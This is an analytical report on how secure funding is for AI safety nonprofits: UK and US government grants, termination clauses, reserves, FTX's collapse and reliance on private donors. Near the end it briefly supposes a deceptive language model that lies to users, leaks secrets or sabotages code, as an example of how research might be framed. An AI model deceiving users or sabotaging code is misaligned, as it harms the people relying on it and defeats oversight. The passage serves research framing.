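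The institute has not announced cancelling any existing awards, although it would have little reason to publicize a cancellation. It did not open two funding rounds that it had told researchers to expect. A nonprofit that had spent the spring preparing an application lost that work and had no agreement to enforce.

Some topics became harder to fund as a result. Research on AI and workers, or on disinformation, fit easily within the systemic grants but would rarely fit a call on alignment. The AI Security Institute did not ban such subjects. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it told applicants that privacy research was relevant if they linked it to AI safety and security risks, and that it welcomed policy studies that matched the project's priorities.

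### Budget and staff through 2026

The institute gets its money from its parent department, DSIT. The Treasury sets DSIT's budget for several years at a time in a spending review. The June 2025 review came four months after the renaming and gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

That sum covers four years and represents a cut in annual funding. DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, which is 9% less. The department said this would "maintain current operations". Inflation also reduces the value of the fixed cash amount. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26.

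The institute's funding outlook improved in October 2026, when the government promised it an additional £120 million ahead of that month's budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This would increase the four-year plan by half. If the government spread the new money evenly over the three years to March 2030, the institute would have about £100 million a year in total. The government also promised £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats.

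The institute has also recruited more than 100 technical staff, including former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, and describes itself as "scaling rapidly". It has shown no sign of the staff losses that NSF suffered.

### The turn toward defense

The AI Now Institute, a US research group often critical of the AI industry, objected to the new direction soon after the announcement. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the military use of advanced AI. She argued that such use could itself threaten national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would let officials declare the systems safe too early, and she wanted independent testing "insulated from industry partnerships".

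The public record gives limited support to the worry about defense. None of the 20 systemic grants is about weapons or military operations, and Kyle said the work with the defense laboratory assesses what advanced AI can do in areas of science that have both peaceful and harmful uses. But military work is what the institute would be least likely to publish, so its grants can't show whether the worry is justified.

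Khlaaf's point about industry is stronger. On the day of the renaming, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services, while the institute continued to test Anthropic's models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon later became funders of the Alignment Project, with OpenAI's £5.6 million making up about a fifth of the total. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says each funder may score applications "according to their own criteria", so a company could favor research that suits it. But the institute needs companies' cooperation to test models before release, and it could have funded far fewer projects without the new partners' money.

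Supporters of the security remit can argue that it helps attract funding. The government said its October 2026 package was needed to resist "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed keeping the UK safe from threats among its main aims. An institute already devoted to security was an obvious place to put the money. A minister can also defend alignment research more easily as protection for the country than as a specialist subject.

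The timing suggests the name itself had less effect than this argument implies. In the first spending plan after the renaming, the institute's annual budget fell slightly. The large increase came 20 months later, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Those incidents would have put pressure on ministers whatever the institute was called, though its security remit probably helped it benefit from that pressure.

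### How secure the money is

The institute has no founding statute. It is a directorate of DSIT, so Kyle could change its name and remit in a speech and inform Parliament ten days later. Another minister could presumably merge or close it in much the same way. The institute makes its grants under section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965, which gives the government a general power to support research but doesn't require it to spend anything on AI safety.

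DSIT also describes the figures in its budget plan as a guide, and it reserves the right to move money between years and to "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". A general election is due before the plan ends, and a new government could hold its own spending review.

Individual grants are even less secure. DSIT's published standard agreement for the Alignment Project awards that it funds itself lets either side end the grant at any time with 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks. This is termination for convenience, the power that OMB wants to add to US grants. British departments already use this clause widely because it is in the Cabinet Office's *Model Grant Funding Agreement*, which the UK government's *Grant Agreements* strongly recommends. DSIT's version is harsher than the model in some respects.

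| | Cabinet Office model | DSIT's Alignment Project agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end the grant without fault | The department | Either side |
| Minimum notice | Three months, or a shorter period in proportion to the grant's length | 30 working days |
| Costs up to the end date | The department may choose to pay reasonable costs | No separate provision |
| Cost of laying off staff | Not covered | Not covered |

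Suppose a nonprofit has a six-month grant of £300,000, or £50,000 a month, and DSIT gives notice at the end of the second month. The grant would end halfway through the fourth month, and the nonprofit would lose the remaining £125,000. If DSIT could end grants immediately, as NSF did in 2025, the loss would be £200,000. The notice period therefore gives the nonprofit an extra £75,000, provided DSIT keeps paying until the end date.

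DSIT could also shrink the grant instead of ending it, because the agreement lets the department change the grant's amount or the scope of the work with "reasonable written notice". The agreement also provides for monthly reviews. A grantee can't use the agreement's dispute procedure to challenge a termination. It could still go to court, but DSIT accepts no liability for losses that a termination causes. The institute told applicants that its terms are typically not negotiable.

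Two other conditions matter for nonprofits that rely on private donors. A grantee must tell DSIT about any outside money for the same project, and DSIT may refuse permission to accept it. DSIT may also stop payments, or demand repayment, if the grantee takes money from a funder whose activities are likely to bring the department into disrepute. DSIT must judge this reasonably, but a donor who becomes politically controversial could still put the government grant at risk.

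A British grantee has less formal protection than an American one, because DSIT can end a grant without claiming that its priorities have changed. But the UK institute, unlike NSF, has no known terminations. British grantees may be relying more on ministers' restraint than on legal rights.

The grants are short, which limits how much funding a termination could take away. The institute recommended four to six months for Alignment Project work that it funded directly, compared with six to 24 months for the project as a whole. A nonprofit with such a grant would have to start looking for its next one almost immediately, and the round it would have been waiting for did not open in the summer of 2026.

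## What does a cancelled grant do to a small nonprofit?

The typical US nonprofit that lost government money in 2025 lost 9% of its revenue, but about one in six lost half or more. The damage depends mostly on how much of the budget the money covered and how much cash the organization had saved.

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an AI safety nonprofit losing a government award. This is weak evidence that these groups are safe from cancellations, because few of them held such awards and a group that lost one might prefer not to publicize it. The evidence on harm therefore comes from other organizations, such as food banks, job training charities and physics education projects.

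### What nonprofits reported

The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, runs the most useful survey, which covers charities that spend at least $50,000 a year and leaves out hospitals, schools, churches and grantmakers, among others. Between April and June 2025, 2,737 organizations answered questions about their government funding. About a third had already had that funding disrupted that year. Of all the nonprofits, 21% had lost a grant or contract, 27% had faced a delay or freeze and 6% had received a stop-work order, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Third of U.S. Nonprofits That Serve Communities Lost Government Funding* (2025).

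These figures include state and local money. Levey reported in *Nonprofits Felt Fed Funding Cuts Before The Shutdown* that only 37% of the nonprofits received funds directly from the federal government. But federal cuts can also affect the others, since states get more than a third of their revenue from the federal government.

In early 2026 the institute surveyed 2,328 nonprofits about the whole of 2025. This time 35% of all respondents reported a disruption, as did 49% of those with any government funding, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Small Nonprofits Lost More of Their Budget to Cuts* (2026). Larger organizations had more disruptions, probably because they hold more government awards, but the smallest lost a much larger share of their income when their funding was cut.

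| Annual expenses | Had a disruption in 2025 | Median share of revenue lost, among those that lost government funding |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 20% | 28% |
| $100,000 to $499,999 | 29% | 14% |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 44% | 12% |
| $1 million to $9.9 million | 49% | 5% |
| $10 million or more | 55% | 9% |

The medians hide some very large losses. Among the smallest nonprofits that lost government funding, 29% lost at least half of their revenue.

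Delays also did damage. Among nonprofits with one to six delays, 48% had at least one that lasted 12 weeks or longer. The institute left the smallest organizations out of this figure because too few answered. Of all nonprofits that had a delay, 11% were still waiting for an answer in early 2026.

Nonprofits with funding disruptions were more likely to cut jobs and programs. Among those with paid staff, 30% cut jobs, compared with 20% of all staffed nonprofits. A quarter reduced their programs, compared with 16% of nonprofits overall. Of the nonprofits with disruptions, 70% raised more money from donors, 48% cut expenses, 47% drew on reserves and 17% borrowed.

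Athitakis (2026), in *Federal Cutbacks Hit Nonprofits Hard*, gives much higher figures for some of these actions, including 63% for drawing on reserves and 61% for borrowing. These figures appear to come from a different question. Of the disrupted nonprofits that drew on reserves, for example, about 63% said the disruption was the reason.

It is hard to tell how much of this the disruptions caused. Among nonprofits that had a disruption, 47% drew on reserves, compared with 37% of those that didn't, a gap of 10 percentage points. If 63% of the disrupted nonprofits that drew on reserves did so because of the disruption, that is about 30% of all disrupted nonprofits, much more than the gap. Some leaders may have blamed the government for problems they would have had anyway.

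The survey also has a low completion rate, 6.1% in 2025 and 4.9% in 2026, and it can't include nonprofits that had already closed. It could therefore miss the worst cases.

In February 2026, 380 nonprofits that receive foundation money answered a survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises donors. The group was narrower, but the response rate was much better, at 43%. The sample includes small nonprofits, because the $5 million minimum applies to what their foundation donors give away each year. Axios' *Nonprofits say they are in a crisis* (2026) mistakenly described it as the nonprofits' own annual funding.

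About 30% of these nonprofits had reduced their staff since January 2025, and more than half of those had cut over a tenth of their employees (Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau 2026, *State of Nonprofits 2026*). The share with a budget deficit rose from 22% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Nonprofits most often attributed their deficits to rising costs, so government cuts explain only part of the increase.

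### The physics education projects

Several physics education projects lost NSF grants in spring 2025, Zhang reported for the American Institute of Physics in *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* (2025).

Vashti Sawtelle's project at Michigan State University supported students who transfer from community colleges to four-year universities. When NSF ended the grant, eleven people lost their paid positions. A graduate student also lost the funding for her dissertation. Sawtelle applied to a private foundation for temporary support. Without it, the student would probably have to work two jobs and graduate later.

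The American Association of Physics Teachers' position is closer to that of an independent nonprofit. It managed an NSF-funded network for physics and astronomy teachers at two-year colleges, who often have no colleague in their subject. The grant ended less than a week before the network was due to meet in person. The association went ahead and paid for the teachers' travel from its own budget. It may have been able to reclaim some of this money, since federal rules cover certain commitments a grantee makes before a termination.

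The network's leaders then agreed to run its online events as volunteers, though at a slower pace. Kris Lui, who led the project, thought it unfair to ask this of people who were already overworked.

Portland State University lost grants for two programs. NSF ended Christof Teuscher and Andrea Goforth's grant of nearly $1 million one year into their three-year semiconductor internship program. They had planned a day-long symposium in May to celebrate the internships, but spent the month looking for money instead. *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Andrew Rice lost a three-year, $500,000 grant after he had accepted students for a summer research program, and had to tell them it was cancelled.

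The universities and the association survived these losses, which fell mainly on students and on staff whose pay depended on the grant. A small nonprofit would have a harder time, because a large grant usually also pays for part of its rent, accounting and management, and those costs continue after the project stops.

### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose a nonprofit spends $3 million a year and has $1 million in reserve. If the government ends a grant that covers 30% of its budget, the nonprofit loses $900,000 a year, or $75,000 a month, and its reserve can cover the gap for about 13 months. If the grant covered 70%, the gap would be $175,000 a month and the reserve would last less than six months.

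The nonprofit spends $250,000 a month, so its reserve would pay for four months of total spending. Dividing four months by the share of the budget that the grant covered gives the time until the money runs out. That is about 13 months if the grant covered 30% of the budget, and just under 6 months if it covered 70%.

This assumes that the nonprofit keeps spending as before, receives its other income as usual and can use its whole reserve. The table shows two cases in which one of these assumptions changes. In one, the nonprofit sets aside $250,000 for severance pay, leases and other costs of closing down. In the other, it cuts enough spending after two months to halve the gap.

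| | Grant covers 30% of budget | Grant covers 70% of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly gap | $75,000 | $175,000 |
| Reserve lasts, with no changes | 13.3 months | 5.7 months |
| Reserve lasts, with $250,000 set aside | 10 months | 4.3 months |
| Reserve lasts, if the nonprofit halves the gap after two months | 24.7 months | 9.4 months |

Cutting spending early makes the biggest difference, but it usually means layoffs. One nonprofit in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey lost state funding worth about a third of its budget and laid off half its staff.

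The 30% case is much worse than usual for an organization of this size. Among nonprofits that spend between $1 million and $9.9 million and lost government money, the median loss was 5% of revenue. For the nonprofit in the example, that would be $12,500 a month, and the reserve would last more than six years. AI safety nonprofits seem to get only a small part of their income from government, so the 70% case would be rare among them. It is more common elsewhere. According to Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, about a third of nonprofits with government grants get more than half of their revenue from those grants.

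Many nonprofits that receive government grants have little cash. *How long can nonprofits survive without government grants?* (Koob, 2025) estimates what would happen if all of those grants stopped. About 19% of the nonprofits would run out of cash within three months, and 31% within six. Another 20% would have no shortfall, because their other income covers their expenses. The estimates don't account for spending cuts or emergency fundraising, which would make the cash last longer. But they may include cash that donors gave for particular projects, so some nonprofits may have less to spend than the figures suggest.

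A payment delay can use up a reserve too. If the agency froze payments for 12 weeks while the nonprofit kept working, the nonprofit would have to cover about $208,000 in the 30% case and $485,000 in the 70% case. It might get that money back, but in the 70% case it would need nearly half of its reserve while it waited. Contested lawsuits over terminated grants can take more than a year, so in the 70% case the nonprofit would probably run out of money before a court decided its case.

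### The expected value of a grant

A nonprofit deciding whether to apply for a grant might also want to know how much of the money it can expect to receive. Suppose the agency pays the grant in T equal payments, one at the start of each month, and the chance of termination in any month is h. The first payment is certain. The second arrives only if the grant isn't terminated in the first month, which has probability 1 − h. The third arrives with probability (1 − h)², and so on.

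Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of payments, (1 − (1 − h)^T)/h. Dividing by T gives the expected share of the grant:

(1 − (1 − h)^T)/(hT)

For a three-year grant, T is 36. The expected share is about 92% if the monthly chance of termination is 0.5%, and 72% if it is 2%. If the grant is $900,000 a year, or $2.7 million in total, the nonprofit would expect about $2.48 million in the first case and $1.94 million in the second.

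NSF pays in arrears, but it repays allowable costs up to the termination date, so the result should be about the same. The formula excludes money the grantee recovers later, for example through a court order.

The lower rate is closer to NSF's record. NSF terminated an estimated 3% to 5% of its active grants in spring 2025, which would equal a monthly chance of roughly 0.3% to 0.4% if it happened every year. A 2% monthly chance would mean losing more than a fifth of grants each year, much worse than NSF's overall record but far better than what happened at Harvard.

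On this measure, a government grant looks like a fairly good bet even at the higher rate, but hardly any nonprofit would receive the average amount.

| Monthly chance of termination | Average share paid | Chance of receiving every payment | Average share paid if the grant ends early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 84% | 49% |
| 2% | 72% | 49% | 44% |

At 2%, about half of grantees would get the full grant, and the rest would get less than half of it on average. A nonprofit that planned to spend 72% of its grant would be too cautious if the grant survived and could still be in serious trouble if it were cancelled.

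### When grants end together

These differences can even out for an organization with many grants, as they do for an insurer with thousands of customers, but only if the grants end for separate reasons.

Suppose the nonprofit gets its 70% from seven government grants of $300,000 a year each, and each has a 5% chance of ending in a given year. On average, it loses $105,000 of annual funding each year whether the grants end separately or all at once, but the risk to the organization is very different in the two cases.

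| | Grants end independently | Grants all end together |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual funding lost | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Chance of losing no grants | 70% | 95% |
| Chance of losing three or more | 0.4% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all seven | Less than one in a billion | 5% |

If the grants end independently, the nonprofit will lose one every few years. Each loss leaves a gap of $25,000 a month, which its $1 million reserve could cover for 40 months. If the grants end together, the nonprofit will probably go many years without a loss, then lose all seven and run out of money in under six months. The average loss is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether the nonprofit will survive.

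The 2025 terminations were much closer to the second case. According to a staff union list that Zhang described, NSF cancelled more than 1,000 grants between April 18 and 25. That was more than half of its terminations that spring. One division, which funds research on learning, lost 213. Most of Harvard's grants also ended at about the same time. Terminations nearly stopped after the summer, so a constant monthly rate describes neither period well.

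Grants that share an agency, subject or university can be cancelled together. An AI safety nonprofit might have its own NSF grant and subawards from two NSF grants held by one university. A dispute between the government and that university could end both subawards, and a change in NSF's priorities could end all three sources of income.

The same problem can affect a whole field. A study by Gordner and Driggers for the University of Hawaii's economic research group identified 74 politically vulnerable federal grants to 59 nonprofits in the state, with $126 million still unpaid. Programs for Native Hawaiians accounted for more than half of the money. A single policy change toward those programs could therefore hurt many organizations that might otherwise have helped each other.

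When many grants are cancelled at once, the money is also harder to replace because more organizations are looking for donors. *Lost Funds*, by States United and Grant Witness, counts more than 20,000 recipients whose federal funding has been disrupted, including local governments and businesses. Koob's organization estimated that private foundations would have to increase their giving by 282% to replace all government grants to nonprofits.

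Even groups that never took government money have noticed the competition for donors. One nonprofit leader told the Center for Effective Philanthropy that organizations that once relied on federal funding "are now turning to our existing donor base". In the same survey, 44% of nonprofits reported cuts from foundations and 36% reported federal cuts, though these were not necessarily the same organizations. The example above assumes that other income stays steady, which is optimistic if donors are cutting back too.

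AI safety groups mostly rely on donors with a particular interest in AI, so they would compete less with food banks and homeless shelters for donations. But if several lost government awards at once, they would probably all turn to the same few donors.

A new federal grant would take a long time to arrive. According to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026), agencies generally can't start new programs under the stopgap law that funds the government through December 11, 2026, and they tend to delay awards until they know their full budget. One university's successful NSF proposals were already waiting an average of 395 days, or about 13 months. In the 30% case, a nonprofit that applied for a new grant on the day it lost the old one would run out of reserves at about the time it got an answer.

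## Is government money riskier than private donations, and can a grantee limit the risk?

Government money carries more political risk than private money, but a private donor can fail faster and more completely. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its grantees lost promised money overnight, and some had to repay what they had already received. Taking both kinds of money helps limit the risk, though most private funding for AI safety comes from one donor. Grantees can also reword their proposals, which has kept some projects funded but has often changed the projects' stated aims.

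### The FTX Future Fund

FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September 1 it had awarded $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported. On November 11 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that about $90 million of the promised grants would never arrive. If all of that was part of the $160 million the fund had awarded, grantees lost 56% of their awards, a far larger share than NSF grantees lost in spring 2025.

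Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because bankruptcy law sometimes lets a failed company's estate reclaim what the company gave away before it collapsed. The FTX estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. By 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team. That figure covers donations from the whole FTX group, not only the Future Fund.

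Effective Ventures, a charity that supports effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. Some grantees that had received less than $50,000 also got letters demanding repayment. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the FTX estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, except for grantees that had agreed to extend it. Until then, even a grantee that had spent its money as agreed might have had to repay it.

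The research organization MITRE and the statistics website Our World in Data avoided all this because they had turned down Future Fund grants months earlier over warning signs, which they declined to describe. A small nonprofit would have been less able to investigate a donor and would have needed the money more.

### When a donor changes its mind

Fraud on this scale is rare. Private donors more often withdraw because their strategy has changed, and some provide funding to ease the exit. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $2.96 million over two years for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* labels $370,000 of this an "exit grant" for work the funder no longer planned to support. NSF provided no comparable funding to the grantees it terminated.

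Other private funding has also fallen short, with less publicity. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have appeared.

Private donors also have more freedom to punish opinions, because the First Amendment, which saved some of the University of California's grants, doesn't apply to them. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, three days after announcing it.

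| | US science grants | Private donations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss | An estimated 3% to 5% of NSF's active grants in spring 2025 | No reliable rate, but one failure can end every unpaid grant |
| Warning | None in 2025 | None from FTX, two years of funding in Lightcone's case |
| Money already paid | Safe if the grantee spent it on allowable costs | Usually safe, unless the donor goes bankrupt |
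| Recovery of unpaid money | Roughly 30% of the NSF grants cut off in 2025 | Depends on the agreement, with poor prospects in a bankruptcy |
| Protection for opinions | First Amendment | Only what the agreement provides |

A nonprofit can replace a small private grant much faster than a federal one. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants, decides on requests of up to $20,000 in five days on average, while NSF can take more than a year. A donor that pays most of a nonprofit's budget is much harder to replace.

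### Dependence on Coefficient Giving

The funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million in 2025, of which $409 million, or 72%, came from Coefficient Giving. The total counts some money twice because these funders also give to one another, and part of the $409 million went to work outside AI safety. If only the $351 million that Coefficient reports for AI safety, security and training is counted, its share of the reduced total is still about 69%.

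That share may fall to just over half in 2026. Coefficient has allocated $1 billion across all catastrophic risks, and Manifund expects about $850 million from the other funders. The largest of those funders, the OpenAI Foundation, has no application process for AI safety work, so few nonprofits can budget for its grants.

Some of the alternatives depend on the same fortune. Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. A nonprofit with grants from both is therefore less diversified than it looks.

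Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes testing for this kind of dependence by asking whether any other funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. He thinks no other funder could do so for many of Coefficient's grantees. He has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, so the dependence can affect research even when no money is withdrawn.

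Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs a fund, so he would benefit if people took his advice to spread their money around. He also gives a serious argument against that advice. If many funders can act alone, a harmful project needs money from only the most optimistic one. He concludes that a handful of large funders would be better than one or a hundred. That seems right for grantees too, since they need a second funder that could plausibly replace the first.

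### Do government and private losses coincide?

Suppose a nonprofit has a 5% chance each year of losing its government money and a 5% chance of losing its main private donor. If the losses are independent, it will lose both in the same year about once in 400 years. If half of all government losses come with a private loss, it will lose both about once in 40 years.

The two big funding shocks so far came at different times. FTX collapsed just before governments began to fund AI safety on a visible scale. When the US government cancelled grants in 2025, several private funders were growing, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than twice as much to AI safety as in 2024. Two episodes can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a mix of public and private money would have helped.

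But government and private funding are becoming more closely connected. The UK institute's Alignment Project pools government and private money, so a grantee there could lose both in one decision. Much of the expected growth in private giving depends on the value of AI companies. Lewars puts the potential windfall at more than $37 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. A collapse in AI company values could shrink these donations and make AI a lower priority for governments.

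A grantee whose private donor is disgraced could also lose its UK institute funding, because the institute's grants include a disrepute clause.

### Limiting the damage

A nonprofit can limit its risk by capping the government's share of its income. With a cap of 20%, a reserve worth four months of spending would cover the loss of all its government money for 20 months. But the nonprofit may have to turn down work to stay under the cap. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed 82 researchers whose NIH grants had come under political attack in 2003. A quarter said the controversy had made them more likely to look elsewhere for money, yet all but eight had already applied to NIH again. In interviews, researchers said that only federal grants could pay for projects as large as theirs. AI safety groups can turn down government money more easily, because Coefficient makes grants of up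 to $160 million. However, a cap does little to reduce the risk of losing funding if the nonprofit comes to depend on a single private donor instead.

A grantee can limit the risk by getting money from more than one government. Dana Fisher, who studies climate policy at American University, got a grant from Norway's research council when George W. Bush was president and US money for climate work was scarce. SecureBio sells tests to the US and the EU. But each additional government requires its own applications, accounts and reports, and some funding is closed to foreign applicants.

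This strategy fails when governments change direction together. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments verify AI safety, traces the British and American renamings to separate causes but describes both governments as retreating from pre-release testing for catastrophic risks. However, Britain expanded its alignment grants while the US was cancelling science awards, so a grantee with money from both would have had some protection.

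A nonprofit that holds as much cash as the government still owes on a grant can finish the project if the grant is terminated. On the first day of an $800,000 grant, that means holding $800,000, enough to do the work without the government. A more realistic reserve would cover the cost of winding down the project and a few months of wages. Even a full reserve could be too small if several grants ended together, or if a bankrupt donor's estate demanded the return of money that the nonprofit had already spent.

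Small grantees can rarely change the termination clause in a government grant. They can negotiate more with private donors, who may agree to pay in advance, give notice before ending a grant, or cover closing costs. A notice period is worth little, however, if the donor goes bankrupt. A nonprofit with a subaward from a university can ask the university for prompt payment and early warning, but this can't override the agency's power to end the main grant. Negotiating any of these terms takes legal advice and some goodwill.

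A grantee can limit its losses by working in stages. If a project publishes a usable test or dataset every six months, people can still use those releases if the money stops. But preparing each release takes time, and the schedule favors questions with quick answers. Staging doesn't suit a study that needs to compare the same people or systems over several years, and it doesn't cover salaries after a termination.

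### Rewording proposals

Rewording a grant is easier than any of these measures. In guidance from March 4, 2025, NIH told staff to have "DEI language" removed from awards that contained it but did not support DEI activities.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the public summaries of continuing NIH grants in 2024 and 2025. Of 5,461 grants whose summaries had contained a word on a later NIH screening list, 39.7% lost every such word within a year, up from 0.08% the year before. The projects kept their funding, but nobody knows how many would have lost it without the edits.

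BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes an earlier study that also followed the same grants over time. In 1,967 pairs of abstracts, diversity-related words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. Across 17,701 grants, the use of diversity-related words fell by 25% between January 2024 and June 2025. The steepest drop came in November 2024, before the new administration took office. Some researchers may have anticipated the change, but Xie and colleagues found signs that summaries were edited after NIH issued the awards, which could make the drop look earlier than it was.

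Trent Ford, Illinois' state climatologist, won an NSF grant after his team reworded its proposal. The proposal, on Midwestern farming, included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers, which had helped under the previous administration. NSF asked the team to remove it and confirm that they would talk to "all American farmers", then approved the grant in April 2025, Grist reported. Ford also said that proposals plainly about climate change got through if they avoided the phrase. The number of NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. NSF also approved fewer climate grants, so rewording explains only part of the fall.

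### Does the research change too?

The best argument for rewording is that word searches flag some grants by mistake, and a synonym can prevent that. An AI researcher loses nothing by writing "systematic error" instead of "bias". Refusing on principle to change a word would be hard to justify if it meant laying off a team.

But the edits at NIH often changed more than wording. Reviewers working with Xie and colleagues compared the old and new versions of 70 summaries from which the name of a racial or ethnic group had disappeared. In 49 of them, the new version changed an aim or another substantive part of the study concerning that group. In 20, only the wording changed.

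It is less clear that the researchers changed their work. Projects that dropped a group's name from their summaries registered new clinical trials naming that group about as often as projects with unchanged summaries (6.4% versus 6.2%). Many researchers may have kept to their original plans, or the effects may take longer to appear.

Kempner's survey gives more direct evidence that some researchers change their plans. About half of the 82 respondents had removed "red flag" words from later proposals. One now described studying "women at risk" instead of "sex workers". Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. NIH had not cancelled any of the criticized grants, so the controversy alone was enough to prompt these changes. But these researchers had been singled out by name, and about half of those invited did not answer,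 so other researchers may be less likely to make such changes.

Self-censorship can also spread beyond grants. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studied economists' working papers, which the government doesn't review. After early 2025, papers from universities that relied heavily on federal money became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use flagged words about gender, race or the environment, compared with papers from other US universities. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects, which suggests that some economists changed topics. The decline also appeared in papers without federal funding. The effect is small, and it was not statistically significant when the study classified each author only by their own university.

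### When rewording fails

Replacing a flagged word with a synonym protects a project only if officials object to the word rather than the subject. Among NIH grants that named sexual and gender minorities, 46.7% were terminated at some point, compared with 4.8% of all grants. Xie and colleagues found that a large gap remained after they accounted for the number of flagged words, and concluded that the terminations targeted the population itself.

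Applicants may also not know which words to avoid. Government Executive (2026) reported that NIH began using a text-analysis tool in December 2025, but that its employees had not received the list of words and were guessing at it from past problems. Critics of DEI research quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* also plan to check whether scientists who once had DEI-related grants are still getting money for reworded projects.

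A label chosen to please one administration can put a project at risk under the next. A scientist at the Department of Agriculture told Grist that a project on growing plants without soil had been labeled climate research only to satisfy the Biden administration. The Trump administration then eliminated it along with everything else marked "CC", for climate change.

### From "safety" to "security"

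AI safety researchers have less reason to drop the word "safety" than the two institutes' new names suggest. The words "bias" and "misinformation" are known to have caused trouble, but there is little evidence that "safety" has. Still, funders have changed their own wording. Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation, has renamed its AI Safety Science program "Science of Trustworthy AI". Manifund describes AI Forge, NSF's joint program with DARPA, as funding research on "interpretability, control, robustness and assurance". All four are familiar subjects in AI safety, so an applicant could describe such work accurately without using the word "safety".

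"Security" is a bigger change because it usually implies an attacker. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* argues that the name matters little as long as the work covers both misuse and technical failures. It compares focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is safe. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, an essay by a cybersecurity specialist, warns that many people now use "AI security" to mean stopping China from stealing American models. A model that is perfectly secure in that sense could still be dangerous to its users.

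Researchers studying whether language models deceive their users could truthfully call the work security research if they wanted to know whether a deceptive model might leak secrets or sabotage code. They could run the same experiments and explain a real benefit to a new audience. But if they recast the project as a study of whether hackers can make a model lie, they would have to test attacks, and they might never find out whether the model lies without an attacker, which was the original question.

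The new wording can also bind grantees. NIH described the titles and abstracts it had renegotiated as terms of the award, so a grantee that uses the rewritten text to disguise its work may be promising work it doesn't intend to do. It is safer to change the wording freely as long as the experiments stay the same, and to look for another funder if they have to change.

Even harmless rewording makes public spending harder to track. NIH's software classifies awards as minority health research based on their text. Of the continuing projects in that category whose summaries stopped naming a racial or ethnic group, only 15.7% stayed in it, although all were still funded. If AI safety researchers stop using the word "safety", anyone who counts grants by keyword could wrongly conclude that the government has stopped funding their research.
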